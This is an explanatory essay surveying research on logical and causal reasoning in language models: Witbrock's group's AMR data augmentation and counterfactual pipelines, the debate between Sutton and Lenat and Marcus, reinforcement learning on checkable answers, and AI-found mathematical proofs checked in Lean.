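Every score rose, but not all of the gain came from logic. An earlier method that made random edits to AMR graphs, without using any laws of logic, had already brought DeBERTa to 75.9 percent on ReClor. The laws added less than two points to that. On LogiQA, the random edits account for about half of GPT-4's gain.

The paper also reports that GPT-4's accuracy on ReClor fell from 89.6 to 24.8 percent when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the drop is more likely due to a fault in the prompt or the scoring, and the result is poor evidence against step-by-step reasoning.

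A more convincing result comes from a simpler set of problems in which the researchers reworded one rule by contraposition. RoBERTa scored 99.7 percent on two-step problems after training with the AMR method, against 74.0 percent after training with an older method based on templates. These problems tested the skill that the training was meant to teach, which is recognising a rule in a different form. *Developing And Assessing Language Models For Logical Reasoning Over Natural Language*, an Auckland thesis that includes the method, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on such exams when the answer options were shuffled or the correct one was changed, although the order of the options would not affect a reasoner that understood the argument.

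Cycorp used logic to draw conclusions, whereas Bao's method uses it to prepare training data for a model that then answers without a logic engine. *LFC-DA* (2025), by other researchers, develops the same idea. It converts text into logical formulas, searches for equivalent ones, and has a language model write them out as new training sentences.

### Separate modules in one network

*Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?* (Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) puts the structure into the network itself, using several language models as modules. One module processes every input and is meant to learn what all the tasks have in common. Each of the others specialises in one kind of input, and a router chooses which specialist to use by grouping similar texts.

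Without further constraints, the general module and the specialists could all learn the same things. The researchers therefore added a penalty on mutual information, which measures how much one module's internal state reveals about another's and is zero when the two are independent. The word "causal" in the title refers to this independence between modules and does not mean that the network models causes in the world.

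This resembles Witbrock's 2019 distinction between narrow skills and knowledge that many tasks can share, except that both are now learned. Gendron and colleagues report that the constraints can improve results on reasoning tasks unlike those in training. They also found that the modules always relied partly on the original language model's general abilities, which survived further training. So ordinary training on text had already produced some of the reusable structure that the design was meant to create.

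### Reasoning about causes

The group's causal work comes closest to what Witbrock said excited him most. It deals with counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, knowing that coffee drinkers earn more does not tell us whether they would have earned less without coffee, because something else might cause both the coffee drinking and the higher pay.

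In *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2024) split the task into steps and gave each one to a language model. One of their test questions describes an imaginary world where living near a college or having a hidden factor causes people to drink coffee, and drinking coffee or having the hidden factor causes a high salary. It then asks whether a person who lives near a college and does not have the hidden factor would have a high salary if they drank coffee.

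1. The model reads the text and draws a graph of what causes what:

```
near college   →  coffee
hidden factor  →  coffee
hidden factor  →  salary
coffee         →  salary
```

2. It works out any hidden causes from what the text says. Here the text states that the hidden factor is absent.
3. It sets coffee drinking to "yes" and removes the arrows that lead into it. The person now drinks coffee because the question says so, whatever the usual causes are.
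4. It predicts the salary from its direct causes alone. The hidden factor is absent but the person drinks coffee, and either one is enough, so the salary is high.

The general formula is

P(Y | do(x), x′, y′) = Σᵤ P(Y | do(x), u) × P(u | x′, y′)

Here x′ and y′ are the values that actually occurred, u is a possible state of the hidden causes, and do(x) means forcing X to take the value x. The formula adds up the predictions for Y under this change across every possible u, weighting each by how well that u fits the facts. In the coffee example only one u is possible, so the sum has a single term.

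GPT-4o drew the correct graph for this question but then answered that the salary would be low. It treated "hidden factor or coffee" as if both were necessary. A short conventional program, given the rule, would not make this elementary mistake.

Across the full set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50 percent, the results were poor:

| Model and method | Percent correct |
| --- | --- |
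| GPT-4o, drawing its own graph | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o, given the true graph | 60.5 |
| GPT-3.5, drawing its own graph | 52.3 |
| GPT-3.5, given the true graph | 49.8 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 59.8 |
| GPT-4, with a prompt for causal reasoning | 62.3 |

Gendron and colleagues conclude that the last step, prediction, is the bottleneck, because GPT-4o was still wrong on about 40 percent of questions when it had the true graph. They are right, but graph errors also matter, since having the true graph raised GPT-4o's score by eight points. In the table, the method as a whole also did no better than simply asking GPT-4. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what later models can do.

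The method is also hard to test on real events, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The researchers tried it on a news report about Malaysia's economy, asking what would have followed if the pandemic had been mild and the government had not changed. The model predicted a better economy, which is plausible but could not be checked, and they offer it only as an illustration.

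Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues (2025) found a partial way around this in *Causal Cartographer*. They used a language model to build a graph of 975 variables and 1,337 causal links from 500 news events from 2020 about oil prices. The model collected causes that journalists had already stated, rather than having to discover them, and recorded each variable's value in each report.

The researchers then looked for pairs of reports that could be used to test each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that demand is equally weak in two reports, but the price falls in the first, where producers do not cut output, and holds steady in the second, where they do. The researchers could then ask what the price in the first report would have done if producers had cut output, and take the answer to this counterfactual question from the second. This works only if the recorded causes fully determine the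 price.

They used this approach to make a balanced set of 400 counterfactual and ordinary questions. A language model answered them one variable at a time, given only the relevant direct causes or effects at each step. On questions with a fixed set of answers, it was about as accurate as with a standard prompt for causal reasoning. On numerical counterfactuals, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had much lower errors with this method, but on ordinary numerical questions the standard prompt worked better.

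The clearest benefit was efficiency. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, the method reduced input text by 72 percent and output text by 91 percent. With the standard prompt, that model ran out of time on most of the questions.

*Causal Cartographer* is also the closest the group came to Cyc, since it stores explicit, reusable statements. One chain in the graph connects a report on palm oil to several others through food prices. A language model does the reading that Cycorp's staff once did, but any mistakes in the news reports carry over into the graph. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes knowledge of the full causal graph, which nobody can guarantee for real events.

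## Learning alone, a separate logic engine, or a mixture

Witbrock's view lies between two others. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers should stop building human knowledge into AI and rely on general methods that improve with more computing power. Doug Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that trustworthy AI needs an explicit reasoning engine alongside the language model. In late 2026, learned models proved several famous conjectures and a separate program checked the proofs, which gives each side new evidence.

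### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into AI programs has repeatedly helped at first, then held progress back as computing became cheaper. Chess researchers spent years encoding what people understand about the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with a way of judging positions that they learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

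Sutton names both search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computation, so his essay does not argue against step-by-step reasoning. He objects to people deciding what goes into the system. He thinks the world is too complex for that, and that researchers should build in only the methods for finding things out.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute", and that it was basically the same as Sutton's. He recalled that people then worked on reasoning "as a separate thing from language models". Sutton, however, puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and wants agents that learn continuously from their own experience. So one can accept the bitter lesson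 and still think that language models lack something important.

The history is persuasive, but chess and Go are favourable cases for learning because a program can play millions of games and find out who won each one. Much of the reasoning that interested Witbrock, such as drawing conclusions from scientific papers, has no such clear result to learn from.

### Lenat and Marcus's reasoning engine

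*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists 16 abilities that a general AI needs before people can trust it where mistakes can do serious harm. They include explaining the reasoning and sources behind an answer, revising a conclusion in light of new facts, and recognizing the limits of its own knowledge. The language models of the time did poorly on most of them. ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

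Their alternative is the kind of argument Cyc produces. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling?

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves her.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
3. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, and the person saw it happen.
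4. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

Each rule holds only most of the time, so the argument is strong but not a proof. But anyone can inspect the steps and reject a bad one. Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to catch a language model's false statements and to draw and explain conclusions the model had missed. The language model would supply fluent English and suggest new rules for Cyc.

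The same paper contains the best evidence against a general logic engine. Lenat writes in a footnote that Cyc's general theorem prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so Cycorp switched it off around 2013. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. More than 1,100 specialised reasoners did the reasoning instead. When they were too slow for a new application, Cycorp asked human experts how they avoided the slow reasoning, and often wrote another specialised reasoner based on the answer. This is a clear example of what Sutton criticises, people building their own discoveries into AI systems.

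A follow-up, *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), argues that language models are still untrustworthy and brittle, but criticizes Cyc as proprietary and complex. It therefore argues for explicit reasoning in general, without committing to Cyc.

Witbrock shares Lenat and Marcus's goals and much of Sutton's method. He wanted reusable knowledge and long chains of reasoning, but he wanted machines to learn to produce both. One of his 2019 slides is headed "Freeing inference from logic". Lenat and Marcus could reply that without logic, there is no guarantee that inference from true premises leads to true conclusions.

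### Training on checkable answers

In the 2019 slides, the moves of Witbrock's reasoning game included deduction, inductive and abductive steps (abduction is inference to the best explanation) and "other reliable skills". Since 2024 developers have trained language models in a way that resembles this game:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass certain tests.
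2. It writes several attempts, each with its working.
3. The program checks each final answer and awards, say, 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Training makes the words in the successful attempts more likely and the words in the failed ones less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by comparing each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

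If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no attempt scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. OpenAI did not publish its own recipe, but the host of Noah Goodman's talk in CBMM's *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling* thought one of its basic ingredients was closely related to ideas from Goodman's group.

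Like TRAIL, the theorem-proving system that Witbrock worked on at IBM, such a model learns from rewards what to try next. But TRAIL began with random play, while a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text. A language model can also work on problems written in English, as long as something can check the answer, whereas TRAIL needed them in logic. However, a language model can write invalid steps, which TRAIL could not do because a prover carried out its moves.

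The last difference matters most for reliability. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is correct, so the bad method earns the full reward. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the correct answer is 1/3. Training on enough varied problems will discourage this trick, but checking only the final answer cannot show that the reasoning was sound. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is closer to Witbrock's game because its moves are steps in the proof checker Lean, which rejects invalid ones.

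Van den Broeck (2025), in *Reasoning about Large Language Models*, compares deductive algorithms with transformers, the networks behind language models. Deductive algorithms are correct on every problem they cover, but they cover few and can take impossibly long. Transformers are correct on many problems, have unlimited scope and run in reasonable time. He then asks whether deductive algorithms still have a purpose. Mathematical work from late 2026 suggests that one purpose is checking what a transformer has found.

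### A counterexample and a conjecture

The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving points that respect addition and scaling. An operator that doubles horizontal distances and triples vertical ones keeps points on the horizontal axis on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, but at least two, every linear operator has a smaller invariant subspace. The open question was whether this also holds for every bounded operator on ℓ², a space of infinite lists of numbers.

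*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts how an internal Claude model found a counterexample on 14 November. The model built its operator as the limit of a sequence. Each operator in the sequence extends one on a larger finite space, and applying that finite-space operator enough times sends every point to zero. The proof assumes that an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction. Nine days earlier, while working on the problem, Claude had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a more modest question. OpenAI had kept the blocks of its operator separate, whereas Claude joined copies of one block with small disturbances.

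The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture asks, in effect, whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random bits while reading exponentially fewer of them than an ordinary computer. After T reads, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has appreciable influence on it. Influence is the change in the polynomial when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

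f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. x₂ has the same influence as x₁. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, fill in its value and repeat until the polynomial hardly varies. If an influential bit always exists, this takes few enough reads to rule out an exponential quantum advantage on most inputs.

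The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used a research system running a non-public Anthropic model to work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. On the third day, the system had a complete proof that Lean accepted. The proof builds on earlier ideas from human mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, trusts the proof because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have gone over it and understood it. He says he does not know what PSI's system added to the model, so the result may not be due to the network alone.

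### Does reliable reasoning need outside structure?

These results support Sutton's position on finding arguments. Nobody wrote a theory of invariant subspaces into Claude by hand, yet it produced a proof that specialists had sought for decades. In August, the mathematician Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that if language models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, they are so fast that they would be producing far more results. His post dated quickly, as he had expected, when OpenAI released 372 results at once on 6 October.

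Lenat and Marcus have a stronger case when the task is to establish that an argument is correct. Experts had been wrong about invariant subspaces before. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced the opposite answer in 2013 but withdrew their proof after a gap was found within days, and Per Enflo posted another proof of the opposite answer in 2023. Lean can check a proof without depending on a reader's stamina. One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and the main reason to believe the proof was its Lean certificate. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, calls the paper impossible to read without AI help.

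But Lenat and Marcus wanted the symbolic engine to draw the inferences and the language model to handle the English. In these proofs, the learned model drew the inferences instead, and Lean only confirmed that each step followed. A formal proof also doesn't provide the kind of explanation Lenat and Marcus asked for. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A program can check every line, but nobody will learn why the theorem is true by reading them.

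Lean also leaves one job to people. It shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody has to confirm that the statement means what it should. In plain words, the one for the invariant subspace problem is:

```
There is a bounded operator T on ℓ² such that,
for every closed subspace M,
if T maps M into M, then M is {0} or all of ℓ².
```

In an outside check, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026), Go Check Yourself unpacked every definition in this statement and found that the statement matches the original problem. Three separate checkers accepted the proof. The auditors then removed the word "closed", which makes the statement false, and the proof failed, as it should.

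In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine a proof announced by OpenAI that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. They found that the Lean version does not correspond to the written argument, so a formal proof may be valid even when the written one is faulty. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. But that result describes the worst case over all possible texts. People can still check a three-line statement, and the statement is what matters for deciding whether a theorem is true.

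Witbrock's 2019 proposals come closest to what happened, which was that a learned system reasoned in a language-like form and also produced an exact version of its reasoning with little human help. The proposals fit well only in mathematics, where an exact version exists. The proof checker Lean cannot check whether the person in Lenat and Marcus's example is smiling, and Witbrock's request that a system put bounds on its own unreliability matters most in such cases.

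Researchers could go a long way towards settling the dispute by measuring how often a model's finished proofs are wrong when it has had no checker, either while working or afterwards. OpenAI's October release offers a start, because only some of the 372 results came with Lean certificates. If nearly all the others survive formal checking, training alone can produce reliable reasoning in mathematics. If some fail, and the proportion doesn't shrink in later models, reliable reasoning needs the outside check.

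### Who writes the knowledge down?

Lenat and Marcus return to Cyc's founding argument, that people leave the obvious unsaid. Readers of "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". Cycorp's staff collected such sentences and entered what the writers had taken for granted, such as that horses have heads and barns have roofs. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, and ChatGPT got a question of this kind wrong in 2023.

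A model may not need somebody to write the missing sentence, because a network can pick up the same information by learning to predict stories in which horses raise, turn and shake their heads. Claude's use of the OpenAI construction is a more striking case of learning from text. Claude read about a method, changed it and applied it to a harder problem within nine days. This is very close to what Witbrock meant in 2019 by knowledge that one can acquire by reading and reuse widely.

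Models have also become much better at writing knowledge in logic. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL, Cyc's formal language, a question about whether someone had touched a blue thing in Paris on a particular day. GPT-3's translation made the date, rather than the person, the one doing the touching. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude could raise the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent and write a formally verifiable proof of the result. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model, because there is far more public Lean code to learn from than CycL, and Lean reports errors that a model can fix.

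These proofs still rely partly on material that people wrote. The Lean files for the invariant subspace problem are only 3,753 lines long because they draw on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have built over years. Mathlib is a knowledge base in the old sense, explicit and reusable, and it has succeeded where mathematicians already agreed on exact definitions. Everyday concepts seldom have exact definitions, so the mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found in mathematics would probably be worse for news reports or medical notes.

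A middle course is to use logic to produce training material for the network. Lenat and Marcus suggested that Cyc could generate millions or billions of common-sense statements, and Witbrock's group did something similar on a small scale with its logically rewritten sentences. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". The modest gains in the Auckland experiments don't show who is right, because they came from much smaller models or from adding sentences to the question.

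A direct test would compare two copies of a current model, one of which has access to Cyc's tens of millions of rules or has been trained on statements derived from them. Both copies would answer new questions about things people rarely state. If the copy with the rules did clearly better, that would show that hand-written knowledge still adds something that text does not supply. If it did no better, Cycorp's 2,000 person-years of work would have produced nothing that a model cannot now learn from text.

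### Learning what causes what

The proofs have no bearing on causal inference, the ability that most excited Witbrock in 2024. An invented example shows why good prediction is not enough. A gardener has 100 plants in the sun and 100 in the shade, and gives plant food to 80 of the sunny ones and 20 of the shaded ones. The food has no effect, so 90 percent of the sunny plants and 30 percent of the shaded plants flower whether or not they are fed.

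| | Plants | Flowered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fed | 100 | 78 |
| Not fed | 100 | 42 |

A model trained only on this table would correctly predict a 78 percent chance of flowers for a plant the gardener had chosen to feed. But if she fed all 200 plants, only 60 percent would flower. No amount of data of the same kind would reveal this. The model would need information about the sunlight or results from an experiment.

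Written text contains many reports of experiments and explanations of causes, so a language model can learn that smoking causes cancer in the same way that it learns the capital of France. Working out a cause that nobody has written down is harder. Interaction helps, since a coding agent that changes one line of a program and reruns the tests is performing an experiment. This supports Sutton's insistence on learning from experience, though he wants the agent to keep learning for as long as it operates.

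Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic that used explicit knowledge to interpret statistical links between mutations in patients' DNA and their diseases. The links were very noisy. For each one, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it. In one chain, a mutation affected a nearby gene, whose protein set off a series of reactions that ended in early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that these patients would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patient database. This is a good way to test a causal claim because the explanation makes a new prediction that can fail. However, Lenat and Marcus do not report how many chains passed such a test, and a language model trained on the biology literature might propose the same ones.

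The Auckland group's causal tests are too old to show how well current models reason about causes. A decisive test would use invented worlds, so that no text could contain the answers. The model would be given records like the gardener's, with some causes hidden, and could run a few experiments before predicting the effect of an action it had never tried. A conventional causal-inference program would get the same data. If the model matched that program across many worlds, training would have supplied the causal inference that Witbrock wanted to embed. If the model did well only when it could use the program for the calculation, Lenat and Marcus would be right about this kind of reasoning, even though a learned model can now find proofs without an engine like Cyc.
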